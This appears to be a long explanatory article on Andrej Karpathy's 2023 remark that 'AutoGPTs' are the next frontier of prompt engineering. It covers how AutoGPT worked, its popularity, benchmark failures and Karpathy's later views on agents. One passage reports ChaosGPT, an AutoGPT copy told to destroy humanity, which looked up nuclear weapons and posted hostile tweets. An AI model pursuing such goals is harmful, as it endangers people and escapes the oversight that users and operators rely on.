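# Andrej Karpathy's 2023 post calling AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering"

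## What Karpathy posted in April 2023 and the software it described

On 2 April 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that "AutoGPTs" were the "next frontier of prompt engineering". He took the word from Auto-GPT (later spelled AutoGPT), an open-source program then three days old, which repeatedly calls a language model to work towards a goal the user types in. People have repeated the line since, usually as praise for that program, and lately often to contrast it with his less enthusiastic remarks about AI agents in 2025.

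Developers took his opinion seriously. He was a founding member of OpenAI's research team, later ran AI at Tesla, and had just returned to OpenAI, whose models the program used.

### Calls, prompts and the context window

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in mid-March 2023, was the strongest one available to the public. In a GPT call, software sends text to the model and gets text back. The model stores nothing between calls, so a chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because its software resends the earlier messages each time.

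The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account in one call. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Karpathy (2023), in his May talk *State of GPT*, put one token at about three quarters of a word. GPT-4's standard window held about 8,000 tokens, so the instructions, any documents, the history so far and the answer had to fit in roughly 6,000 words.

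Prompt engineering means writing the input text so that a model does a task well, without changing the model itself. In early 2023 this mostly meant a person at a keyboard trying out different wordings of a single request. (Karpathy later came to prefer the wider term "context engineering", as Willison (2025) recorded.)

### The post of 2 April

Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, created the program. His company applies software techniques from video games to other uses. According to Fortune (2023), Richards uploaded the program to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. Within days he announced an upgrade that let AutoGPT write and run its own Python code. *Can GPT 4 Prompt Itself?*, a video from April, quotes him as saying that this let the program "recursively debug and develop", meaning that it could write a script, run it, read the error message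 and try again. Analytics India Magazine's *Machines Are Getting Better at Coding, Should You Be Worried?* reported that Karpathy was commenting on this upgrade.

In a four-sentence post, Karpathy called AutoGPTs the "next frontier of prompt engineering", adding "imo" to mark this as opinion. He then compared one GPT call to "1 instruction on a computer", said that people could string such calls together into programs, and listed what the programmer has to supply. The copy of the post in *Autonomous Agents Arrive*, an Everyday AI newsletter from the following week, is time-stamped 6:44 PM, 2 April 2023.

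He wrote "AutoGPTs" in the plural and in quotation marks, so he meant a kind of program, and Richards's was the example he had. Others soon used the word the same way. Two weeks later Fortune described Richards's software as the first AutoGPT, with many developers building their own.

In the comparison with a computer, an instruction is the smallest operation a processor performs, such as adding two numbers or copying a value. It takes a long sequence of instructions to do something useful, such as run a payroll. *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, an essay from the same period, developed a very similar comparison in detail. It treated the language model as a processor that operates on text instead of bits. The essay estimated that GPT-4 performed about one such operation per second. A chip performs billions, though each of the model's operations does far more.

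The next item is the "I/O device and tool specs". Computers use software drivers to operate their input and output devices. A language model on its own can only take in and produce text, so the programmer describes in the prompt which tools are available, such as web search or saving files, and how to call them. Ordinary code then scans the model's replies for these calls and carries them out.

The "cognitive loop" is the main program: observe the situation, think, choose an action, take in the result, and repeat. Karpathy listed it among the things to define in the prompt. In practice, the prompt can lay out the steps of thinking within one call, but ordinary code has to handle the repetition because a model stops when its reply ends.

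The phrase "page data in and out of context window" borrows a term from operating systems, which move blocks of data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow disk. Here the context window corresponds to the memory, and files or a database correspond to the disk. The essay put GPT-4, with its 8,000-token context window, on a level with the Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s. The last item, ".run()", is how a programmer starts a finished program in many languages. It is half a joke, but it marks the real change from prompt engineering as people then practised it, which is that the code, rather than a person, writes the next prompt once the program is running.

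The comparison fails on reliability because a processor, unlike a GPT model, gives the same correct result for the same instruction every time. The essay used summarising a text as its example of a basic model operation. It pointed out that a text has many acceptable summaries, that quality varies between attempts, and that GPT models could return different answers to identical input even with the randomness setting at zero. Errors are more likely in long chains of calls. If each call has a 95% chance of being right, the errors are independent and nothing catches them, a chain of twenty calls has only about a 36% chance of being free of errors. Error correction can improve those odds, and the essay predicted that developers would have to invent ways to do it.

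Karpathy made a second version of the comparison in a separate post, though people often combine the two. In it, one GPT call is "a bit like 1 thought", and stringing calls together in loops creates agents, whose goals the user writes in English in the prompt. The newsletter's copy of the first post ends at ".run()" and doesn't mention thoughts, and the video, made about a week afterwards, describes the second remark as coming "later". So Karpathy wrote the second post after 6:44 PM on 2 April, probably within the week.

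The first image leads readers to expect to write and debug software, while the second may lead them to expect a thing that thinks. Karpathy used neither image to judge how well Richards's program worked. The README (the introductory file) of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* soon used the second image, describing the program as one that "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" (LLM stands for large language model). It is unclear whether the phrase came from Karpathy.

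### How AutoGPT worked

AutoGPT ran in a text window and asked the user for a name, a role and up to five goals. SiliconANGLE (2023) gave the example of "RestaurantMappingApp-GPT", whose role was to develop a web app with maps of nearby restaurants and whose goals included writing the back end in Python.

The program put these answers into a long standard prompt. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces the text as of 19 April, with sample goals to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. The goals seem to be left over from an early draft, in which Richards had cast the model as an entrepreneur with a balance of $100.

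The prompt listed constraints after the goals. The model had a short-term memory of about 4,000 words and should save anything important to files. It could expect "No user assistance". It could use only the listed commands. One copy from that spring had sixteen, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing and deleting files, starting a helper agent, running a Python file, and declaring the task complete. The prompt also contained advice, for instance that every command has a cost and that the model should finish in as few steps as possible.

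Finally, the prompt fixed the form of the reply. The model had to answer in JSON, a notation that software can read, with separate fields for its thoughts, its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of itself and a sentence to say to the user, followed by one command with its details filled in. The program acted only on the command. *Decoding Auto-GPT*, a walk-through of a somewhat later version, attributes the other fields to the fact that a model tends to do better when it writes out some reasoning before committing to an answer. When the reply was not valid JSON, the program could make another GPT call to repair it, using a prompt that described an imaginary function as "brilliant at guessing when the format is incorrect".

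The file *AutoGPT/autogpt/chat.py*, which assembled the prompt for each call, shows the paging that Karpathy mentioned. The code started with the standard instructions and some stored memories that seemed relevant, and dropped memories if they took up too much room. It then added past messages, from newest to oldest, until the next one would not fit. Anything older was left out of the prompt unless the program retrieved it from the memory store. The store held each past step as a list of numbers, calculated so that passages with similar meanings got similar numbers, and the program searched it for the closest matches.

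The prompt ended with a short request to choose the next command. A comment in the code explains that the request came last because the material before it could distract the model from choosing one.

By default, *Auto-GPT* asked the user for approval before carrying out commands. According to its README, the user could type "y" to approve one command, "y -N" to approve the next N, or "n" to quit. A separate "continuous" mode ran commands without asking for approval.

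To see how the parts work together, suppose a user names the agent RecipeGPT and asks it to find a recipe for vegan chocolate and save it to a file. *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes the start of a similar run, which would continue roughly as follows using the commands on the April list.

On the first pass, the prompt contains the role, the goal, the standard instructions and the request for a command, but no history. The model replies with a plan (search, read a page, save the recipe), a criticism (do not waste steps on extra searches) and the command "google" with the search words. The user types "y". The program runs the search and adds the model's reply and the list of links it found to its records.

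The model keeps nothing from the first call, so on the second pass the program sends all the instructions again, along with the record of the search. This time the model picks "browse_website" and supplies the address of one of the links and a question about the ingredients and the method. Because a web page can be longer than the context window, the program can use the question to bring back a short answer instead of the full page.

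By the third pass, the prompt contains the search, the page and the recipe. The model outputs the "write_to_file" command with a file name and the text, and the program saves the file once the user approves. One more call should produce the command that ends the run. If the recipe had dropped out of the prompt before the third pass, the model could easily have repeated the search. People often complained that AutoGPT got stuck in loops.

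The basic loop was older than the program. ReAct, a method from 2022, had a model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation of the result. Two weeks before Richards's release, on 17 March, Willison (2023) described the loop in *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop* as plugging tools into a model and feeding back what they return. Richards added the self-criticism, the memory store and a package that anyone with some technical skill could download and give a goal of their own.

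### The rest of the thread

Karpathy also wrote that models are unaware of their own strengths and limits, including their finite context window, and that they can "go off the rails". Reporters were quoting this warning by 4 April, so it dates from the same two or three days as his forecast. Richards had partly addressed the problem in his prompt by stating the limit on short-term memory, but such a statement does not prevent wrong replies.

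Karpathy also asked how an AutoGPT might learn from experience, and saw two ways. In one, the program would have a "reflect" phase after an attempt, in which it would evaluate the outcome, save a record of what happened, and load that record into later prompts as an example to follow. Analytics India Magazine paraphrases him as saying that this allows learning from whatever fits in the context window. The size of the window therefore also limits this kind of learning. AutoGPT did only some of this. It stored its past steps, but it wrote the criticism in each reply before the command ran, so there was no outcome yet to evaluate.

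The other route was to change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the lessons would stay without taking up room in the prompt. Karpathy considered this less straightforward because developers had no ready-made services for retraining a model on large amounts of an agent's experience, whether by fine-tuning on examples or by training on human ratings.

His most speculative suggestion was that AutoGPTs might evolve into "AutoOrgs", much as employees form companies to specialise and work in parallel towards shared goals. These would have an AutoCEO, an AutoCFO and "AutoICs" (individual contributors, the staff who manage nobody). The program had a rudimentary form of this, with commands for starting, messaging and deleting helper agents, which ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5 and took on simple tasks.

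## How the quotation spread and how well AutoGPT worked

Most people who quoted Karpathy's post quoted only its first line, and within ten days some had changed its wording. On 11 April the Twitter account AlphaSignalAI wrote that AutoGPT "might be the next big step in AI" and set out to explain why Karpathy had "recently said" that "AutoGPT is the next frontier of prompt engineering". Christian, who blogs about technology and education, copied this post alongside several others from 11 and 12 April, including one that called AutoGPT the next big thing in AI.

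The new version changed Karpathy's "AutoGPTs" to the singular "AutoGPT" and dropped his "imo". These small edits made his opinion about where a kind of programming was heading read as a recommendation of one developer's program. The new version also left out his warnings from the rest of the thread.

Analytics India Magazine had already presented Karpathy as an advocate of Auto-GPT, although it kept the plural "AutoGPTs" when quoting him. Its article says the program had just over 8,000 stars (bookmarks on GitHub), which suggests a date of 4 or 5 April. The article introduces the quotation with the words "Advocating for the model". The summary at the top of the page, which the magazine labels as drafted with AI, lists Karpathy among prominent figures who see Auto-GPT as "a significant advancement in AI capabilities".

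Some enthusiasts quoted him accurately. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a newsletter essay from mid-April, kept his plural "AutoGPTs" while calling autonomous agents AI's next "killer app". Near the end, it also quoted his warning, including his remarks that models "can just barely do mental math" and that samples (individual replies) can "get unlucky".

### Did the post make AutoGPT popular?

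*Auto-GPT*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, describes Karpathy's post as "prompting a surge in interest" and reports that it received over 4,700 likes in ten days.

Any GitHub user can add a star to a project with one click, so AutoGPT's stars show curiosity and don't mean that people ran the program, which required a paid OpenAI account. Changelog Nightly (2023), an email that lists fast-rising projects, recorded 2,104 stars for AutoGPT on the night of 2 April, 1,509 of them added that day. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital says it reached 100,000 on 21 April.

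| Date in April 2023 | Total stars | Gain that day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,104 | 1,509 | Changelog Nightly |
| 5 | 10,541 | 2,334 | Changelog Nightly |
| 6 | 13,366 | 2,650 | Changelog Nightly |
| 8 | 17,577 | 1,791 | Changelog Nightly |
| 9 | 19,394 | 1,764 | Changelog Nightly |
| 10 | 22,035 | 2,435 | Changelog Nightly |
| 12 | 35,559 | 6,870 | Changelog Nightly |
| 13 | 50,278 | 11,969 | Changelog Nightly |
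| 21 | over 100,000 | not given | Sequoia Capital |

The totals and daily gains do not add up exactly, possibly because the figures in the email were recorded at different times, but the pattern is clear enough. AutoGPT went from about 600 stars on the night of 1 April to about 8,200 on the night of 4 April. It gained roughly 3,000 a day on 3 and 4 April, twice as many as on the day of Karpathy's post. By 8 April the pace had dropped below 1,800 a day. A much larger rise began around 11 April and more than doubled the total in three days.

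The early rise is consistent with Karpathy's post having mattered, but also with other explanations. Richards's announcement of 1 April, which Karpathy quoted, had its own large audience. Brevis Research's *AutoGPT* gives it 4.2 million views, against 1.7 million for Karpathy's post and about 40,000 for Richards's demonstration video of 30 March. That profile is anonymous and dates from 2026, so these are not April 2023 figures. The comparison may also understate Karpathy's part, since his post embedded Richards's announcement and some readers must have found it there. According to the same profile, someone had posted the program to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, about an hour before Karpathy's post, so some of that day's 1,509 stars came before he wrote.

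On 2 April Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor, released a similar program called BabyAGI, which keeps a list of tasks and has a language model carry out the next one, add new ones and reorder the list. Its first version had fewer than 150 lines of code, compared with about 7,300 for AutoGPT by mid-April. Latent Space and Fortune both presented the two programs together, so publicity for one helped the other. Both programs used GPT-4, which was less than three weeks old when Karpathy posted and which many developers were still trying out.

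His post is unlikely to have directly caused the larger rise, which began nine days later. By then people had easier ways to try an agent. VentureBeat reported that AgentGPT, a version that ran in a web browser, launched on 8 April and had over 280,000 users by 17 April. News outlets were also covering ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT that somebody had told to destroy humanity and attain immortality. It looked up nuclear weapons and tweeted rude remarks about people. On 12 April AutoGPT trended on Twitter with more than 6,600 tweets.

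The altered quotation appeared just as this second rise began. It may have brought in some new users, or AlphaSignalAI may only have been writing about a program that was already widely known.

According to Richards's own tweets, which Know Your Meme cites, AutoGPT's stars began to grow on 2 April and it reached first place on GitHub's trending list on 3 April. So Karpathy plausibly amplified the early interest, but the rise had already started when he posted. Hourly star counts from before and after 6:44 PM on 2 April would test this better than daily totals, which cannot separate Karpathy's readers from Richards's.

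Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* shows 187,900 stars on 1 November 2026, the fortieth-highest total on GitHub, and only 198 new ones in a week. People rarely remove a star, so the total still includes most of those given in spring 2023.

### What users found

Few of the people praising AutoGPT in mid-April showed anything it had finished. The favourable reports were mostly about market research, and GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do much the same work if a person typed the follow-up questions. Many users were still installing the program or building tools for it, so it was early to expect much.

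Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, described his results with AutoGPT in a post of 16 April that Gizmodo reproduced. He wrote that it solved some simple, well-defined tasks well but was unreliable "most of the time" on harder tasks that would be truly useful. He also worried about letting it run Python code and use his disk.

Sequoia Capital reached a similar view after trying agents on email digests and travel plans. GPT-4 could divide a job into sensible steps, but the agents often failed to carry them out. Chen reached the same conclusion in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, also published by Sequoia, and called the popular demonstrations "cherry-picked". Sequoia had recently invested in LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building agents, so it had little reason to disparage them.

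Richards had first wanted an agent to email him AI news every day. He told the news site Motherboard that existing models struggled with "tasks that require long-term planning", a remark that Fast Company Middle East repeated. AutoGPT's users ran into a slightly different problem, because it gave them plausible plans but then got individual steps wrong.

### Benchmark results from 2023

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested AutoGPT in two simulated environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop with about 1.2 million products taken from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as one for a 60 by 40 by 40 centimetre folding storage box in faux leather, and can search, click, go back and buy. It succeeds only if the product, its attributes, the chosen options and the price all match the request. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, such as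 heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

The researchers gave AutoGPT each request as its goal and described every possible action as a tool, with one to three examples of its use. AutoGPT performed poorly without examples. They set the models' randomness close to zero. They tested only the first 50 WebShop requests because GPT-4 was expensive, and they used 134 ALFWorld games. For comparison, they ran smaller models that other researchers had trained on demonstrations of these tasks.

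| System | WebShop success | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna, an open model | 0% | 0% |
| Small model trained for the task | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 and one suggestion per step from the small model | 30% | 51.5% |

In WebShop, AutoGPT with GPT-4 made the correct purchase in 12 of 50 attempts (24%), compared with 6% for a rule that always bought the first search result. It bought something in 34 attempts, so about two-thirds of its purchases were wrong. Its small lead over the trained model means little, because a single success changes the score by two percentage points. The trained model could also take up to 100 steps, compared with 20 for AutoGPT.

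AutoGPT's performance depended heavily on the language model. With the same loop and tools, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 doubled the WebShop score and raised the ALFWorld score more than sixfold. Vicuna failed at the outset in WebShop because it could not produce replies in the required format. Much of AutoGPT's weakness therefore came from the models of the time, and better ones could improve the results without any change to the loop.

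Outside advice helped GPT-4, even when it came from a model that performed worse. Five suggestions per step raised GPT-4's WebShop score to 32%. But when Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random suggestions, its score fell from 12% to 6%.

AutoGPT also did poorly in another test that year. *AutoGen* (2023), which presents a competing framework for building agents, describes an attempt to run AutoGPT on MiniWoB++, a collection of small tasks on web pages. It was hard to get AutoGPT to follow the benchmark's instructions at all. This is weaker evidence than the WebShop scores, because AutoGen's developers had less reason than Richards to spend time adjusting his prompt.

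The WebShop and ALFWorld scores come from 2023 models, so they are a fair measure of the program people were sharing that spring but a poor guide to how well later agents work.

### Why runs failed

AutoGPT's best-known fault was getting stuck in loops. When the record of a search had dropped out of the context window and the model repeated the search, the new results pushed out more of the history. The model could also repeat itself while the record was still in the window. Sequoia Capital observed that agents could not determine when to step back from a failing approach.

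If the model made up a fact or treated an unfinished step as complete, the program saved the reply along with everything else. Later prompts then included the mistake as part of the history, with little to show that it was wrong. A person using a chatbot can correct a wrong answer before asking the next question, but AutoGPT's user might only be typing "y" to approve the next command, or be away from the screen.

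Failed runs still cost money. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input to the standard version of GPT-4 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. If each step sends 7,000 tokens, which nearly fills the context window, and gets 500 back, it costs 24 cents, 21 for the input and 3 for the reply. A run of 50 steps then costs $12, of which $10.50 pays for input, most of it instructions and history already sent in earlier steps. Early steps have less history and cost less, so $12 is towards the high end. An agent caught in a loop would keep running up charges at this rate until someone stopped it.

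Small error rates also compound over a long run. The chance of a run without errors is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps, which gave the earlier figure of 36% for 20 steps at 95%. At 99% per step, the chance for 20 steps is about 82%. For 50 steps, it falls to about 8% at 95% per step and 61% at 99%.

The same calculation helps explain why the choice of model made such a difference. If every WebShop run had used all 20 steps, GPT-4's score of 24% would correspond to about 93% success per step and GPT-3.5's 12% to about 90%, so a difference of about three points per step would be enough to double the final score.

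The formula assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, and neither is quite true. A model that misreads a page once will often misread it the same way again, so errors tend to cluster in some runs while others have none. More importantly, an agent can check its work. For example, a model might get 95% of steps right and use a check that catches four in five errors, raises no false alarms and allows one retry. The check would cut the chance of an uncorrected error from 5% to 1.2% per step and raise the chance of finishing twenty steps from 36% to about 79%.

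That calculation depends on a check that can detect errors, and on a second attempt that is no more likely to fail than the first. AutoGPT's built-in self-criticism was a weak check because the model wrote it before the command ran. Running a program gives better information because, if the code crashes, Python returns an error message that doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. WebShop gave no such signal when an agent was about to buy the wrong box.

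## From Karpathy's warnings in 2023 to the "decade of agents" in 2025

On 23 May 2023, seven weeks after his post, Karpathy gave the talk *State of GPT* at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, and advised developers not to use AutoGPT for real work. According to the transcript, *05232023 Build Andrej Karpathy Session* (2023), he said the project had "got a lot of hype recently" and he didn't think it "currently works very well". He still found it interesting as a sign of where the field was going.

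He had just explained why language models make mistakes that a person would catch. A model does about the same amount of computation for every token, and by default it doesn't check its answer. If it picks a poor word early on, it has to continue from there. Karpathy's example was a request for a poem that does not rhyme. GPT-4 might write one that rhymes. It would not check the poem unless the user asked whether it had met the assignment, and then it might correctly answer no.

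A program can ask such questions automatically. Karpathy described several methods in which Python code strings many prompts together, including ReAct and AutoGPT. Another was Tree of Thoughts, then a week old, which generates several partial solutions, scores them and continues with the best. He was repeating his April forecast in more technical terms. He still expected prompt engineering to move from single prompts to programs, but he did not think AutoGPT, the best known of those programs, was ready.

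At the end of the talk he gave similar advice about language models in general. He told developers to use them where the stakes are low, always with human oversight, and to "think copilots instead of completely autonomous agents". A copilot suggests work that a person then accepts, corrects or rejects. He was therefore expressing doubts about autonomous agents in public soon after the post.

### The talk to agent builders in June 2023

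In June Karpathy told a group of people building agents about his own failed attempt. In 2016 he had worked on World of Bits, an OpenAI project that tried to get agents to order flights or food on simple web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Wallstreetcn's *Karpathy最新Agent观点*, a Chinese article that paraphrases the talk closely, names Tim Shi and Jim Fan as his colleagues. Fan had found AutoGPT unreliable in April 2023.

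The team relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to a reward. An agent that clicks and types almost at random hardly ever completes an order, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Karpathy later thought the team should have forgotten about agents and built language models first.

He then warned that agents are easy to imagine and demonstrate but hard to turn into products. Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!*, a machine-made summary of the recording, lists self-driving cars and virtual reality as his other examples. A self-driving car only has to get around the block to make a good demonstration, but it has to handle every street to be a product.

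Karpathy probably also mentioned a decade. In the Chinese paraphrase, he tells the audience that self-driving took ten years to become a product and that agent builders should prepare for ten years of work. The English summary has only "significant time and effort" and "long-term commitment", but an automatic summary could easily have omitted the number. The wording is still uncertain because the Chinese article dates from July 2026, when its writer could have known Karpathy's much-quoted remarks of 2025.

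Karpathy also encouraged the builders in the talk, telling them that they, rather than labs such as OpenAI, were at the forefront of agents. He said that if someone published a new way of training a language model, OpenAI had probably tried it years before, but a new paper on agents was new to the lab too.

Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI Co-founder* (5 July 2023) presented the talk as enthusiasm for agents. Its headline called them "the future" and dismissed self-driving and virtual reality as "diversions", although Karpathy had used both to show how long a product takes. Three years later, Wallstreetcn presented what appears to be the same talk as his latest view, since the World of Bits story and the remarks about OpenAI match. This time it stressed that he was discouraging excitement about agents. The claim that the labs had no lead in agents was badly out of date by July 2026. Even in October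 2025, the agents Karpathy said he used every day came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The "year of agents" and the "decade of agents"

Karpathy left OpenAI again in 2024 and founded Eureka Labs, an education company. On 23 January 2025 he commented on OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could use websites to do things like order food. Global Advisors, a consultancy, quotes him as writing on X that "2025-2035 is the decade of agents". He expected people to start whole "organizations of Operators" for long tasks, such as running a company, an idea that resembles his "AutoOrgs" of April 2023. The forecast was optimistic, though it allowed ten years, and people now cite the phrase "decade of agents" as evidence of his disillusion.

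Others promised quicker results. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called 2025 "the year of AI agents" (Fortune, 2025). In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz traces the claim to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Nvidia and OpenAI both stood to earn money from agents, so neither Huang nor Brockman was a neutral forecaster. Mowshowitz thought the label premature for 2025 and suggested 2026.

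Karpathy answered such claims on 17 June 2025 at an event that the startup investor Y Combinator held for founders. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, summarised his closing message as the "Decade of Agents", with fewer "flashy demos that don't work". Karpathy recalled riding in a prototype Waymo self-driving car in 2014. The car needed no human intervention, so he concluded that self-driving had arrived, but engineers were still working on it eleven years later.

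He expressed the difference between a demo and a product in code: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In Python, "any" returns true if at least one item in a list is true, while "all" requires every item to be true. If an agent tries to book ten trips and gets one right, its developer can film that one and show it to investors. A customer needs all ten to be right, or at least to know in advance which ones will fail.

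For the years in between, Karpathy recommended partial autonomy. He described an "autonomy slider", which lets the user choose how much to hand over to the AI. In the code editor Cursor, for example, a programmer can have the model complete a line, rewrite a selected passage, or work as an agent across the whole project. The more the model does at once, the more a person has to check, so he advised developers to make checking fast and keep the AI on a "tight leash". This repeats his 2023 advice about copilots, but includes agents as one setting on the slider.

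Karpathy had recently run into the demo-to-product gap himself while building an app called MenuGen by "vibe coding", his term for asking a model for software and accepting what it writes. Wang reports that the time savings disappeared soon after the code worked on Karpathy's own computer. Karpathy still had to connect the services that a public web app needs, which their providers had designed for human experts. He urged companies to make their documentation and tools easier for agents to use.

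Later that month he backed the term "context engineering" over "prompt engineering". Willison wrote about the change on 27 June and complained that most people thought "prompt engineering" was a pretentious name for typing things into a chatbot. Context engineering means choosing everything that goes into the context window for the model's next step, including instructions, examples, documents, tool descriptions and the history so far. Karpathy's April 2023 post had already listed tool descriptions and moving data in and out of the window as part of what he then called the next frontier of prompt engineering.

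### What Karpathy meant by an agent

Karpathy gave his fullest account of agents on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 17 October 2025. In the transcript, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel first asks why this is the decade of agents and not the year. Karpathy replied that he was reacting to "over-prediction" in the industry, though he wasn't sure who had started the phrase. He called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used Claude and Codex daily and expected to work with such tools for a decade as they improved.

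A minute later he said that agents "just don't work". The two remarks are consistent because he was now using a much more demanding definition. He told Patel to think of an agent as "almost like an employee or an intern", and asked when Patel would rather give work to Claude or Codex than to the people he employed. Karpathy answered that the agents couldn't yet do that work.

He said the models were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input besides text, and were poor at computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. He also said they lacked continual learning, the ability to remember what they are told from one session to the next.

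Karpathy compared this with sleep, during which people seem to turn some of the day's experience into lasting memory. Language models had no equivalent step for selecting what was worth learning and storing it in their weights. He had raised the same difficulty in the April 2023 thread when discussing how an AutoGPT might learn from experience.

Willison objected the next day that Karpathy was using a different definition of an agent. Willison defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, and he wrote that coding agents of that kind "are here already". He had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before. His objection is correct under his definition, which AutoGPT also met in 2023, though it worked badly. But Karpathy had just described two such programs as impressive, so he and Willison disagreed more about the meaning of "agent" than about the software.

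### Why ten years?

Karpathy based his ten-year estimate on experience rather than a model of progress. He told Patel that he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out. The remaining problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and he said, "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me".

Part of this intuition came from Tesla, where he led work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. He described that work as a "march of nines". A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has reached the first nine, and each further nine (99%, 99.9% and so on) takes about the same amount of work.

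| Reliability | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Total work, if the first nine takes 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 4 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 5 |

Under this rule, total work is proportional to the logarithm of one divided by the failure rate. Each additional nine takes the developer the same amount of work, but the visible improvement shrinks quickly. The second nine raises the success rate by nine percentage points, and the third raises it by less than one.

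Karpathy guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that rate, going from 90% to 99.999% would take roughly seven to ten years. He did not make this calculation himself, and it depends on a loose recollection from one project. Still, it shows how a decade could seem reasonable to him.

Patel questioned the comparison with cars. Self-driving engineers had spent much of their time getting a computer to recognise its surroundings, whereas language models come with a good deal of general knowledge. Running another copy of a model is also far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software is much easier to change and spread than anything physical. He was less sure how much general ability the models already had, since they still had many gaps.

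He also argued that serious software needs high reliability, because one error can expose the personal data of millions of people. But he said that much vibe coding does not carry such risks. A person can also check a draft or a weekend project before anything depends on it. How reliable an agent must be therefore varies by task, and some uses could arrive years before others.

### The trouble with nanochat

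Shortly before the interview, Karpathy had released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a small version of ChatGPT. The code took him a little over a month, and he wrote much of it himself with autocomplete, in which a model suggests the rest of a line or passage as the programmer types. He told Patel that coding agents were "not net useful" for most of the project.

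His main example concerned training a model on eight GPU chips. Each chip calculates how the model's weights should change, and the chips then combine their results. Programmers usually do this with a standard component called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy had written his own routine, but the coding models kept trying to bring the standard component back. They also added error handling he didn't want and used outdated functions. He thought the usual approach was so common in their training data that they misread code that did things differently.

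Agents did help Karpathy with two parts of the project. They helped with a report that was largely routine code, and with rewriting the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in Rust, a language he did not know well. He could check the Rust code because he had tests and a Python version that he understood.

This is one expert's experience with an unusual project, and he didn't compare it with how long the work would have taken another way. It still matters to his forecast. Some people expect very fast progress once AI can do AI research, but Karpathy told Patel that his timelines were longer partly because models were weak at writing code unlike any existing code.

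Karpathy said that GPT-5 Pro, the OpenAI model he consulted for hard questions, was "surprisingly good" compared with what existed a year earlier. But he said the models overall were "not there", and that the industry was trying to "pretend like this is amazing, and it's not. It's slop." Moments later he said, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work." So he was criticising the code that agents produced at the time, and companies that oversold it. In the same conversation he called Claude Code and Codex a "miraculous technology", and when he noticed how negative he sounded, he added, "I'm actually optimistic."

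He made similar comments about groups of agents, telling Patel that he had not yet seen anything convincing that resembled an organisation of language models, but that he expected this to change. He also described current agents as "loopy things" that sometimes "go off-rails", almost the same words he had used about AutoGPTs in April 2023.

### The follow-up post and the press

After the interview drew wide attention, Karpathy wrote on X that ten years should be considered a very bullish timeline for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person). It sounded pessimistic only compared with the hype at the time. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrej Karpathy Says AI Agents Are Not There Yet* also quotes his warning of an "increase in vulnerabilities, security breaches etc".

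Mowshowitz replied that a decade was too long for agents unless "agent" meant AGI. Karpathy used the word in nearly that sense. He described an agent that an employer could hire in place of any member of staff, and his follow-up post applied the ten years to AGI directly. Mowshowitz had the stronger case for agents that do one kind of job well, because Karpathy's reasons for ten years mostly concern abilities that a general employee needs, and a coding agent can be worth paying for without them.

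Much of the coverage missed this distinction. Fortune (2025) reported in a 20 October headline that agents would take "a decade before they even work". Karpathy had said that it would take about a decade "to work through all of those issues", referring to the abilities an agent would need to replace an employee. The headline implies that agents would be useless for ten years, but he expected people to use them during that time as they improved. The article did mention that he used Claude and Codex.

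The remarks became harsher as people retold them. When Karpathy changed his view of coding agents after December 2025, The Decoder wrote in its headline that he had called AI agents "useless" three months earlier. He had actually said that they were not net useful on nanochat but "very useful" for the Rust code. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, wrote in 2026 that Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and "completely reversed his view" two months later. Karpathy did use the word "slop", but Wiblin left out his praise for the agents he was already using every day, which makes the change look larger than it was.

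## What changed from December 2025 to December 2026

Ten weeks after the Patel interview, Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents. On 26 December 2025 he wrote on X, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." The date comes from 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese retrospective on his year. *The guy who coined 'vibe coding'*, a news report on the post, says he also compared the new software to a "powerful alien tool" that had arrived without a manual.

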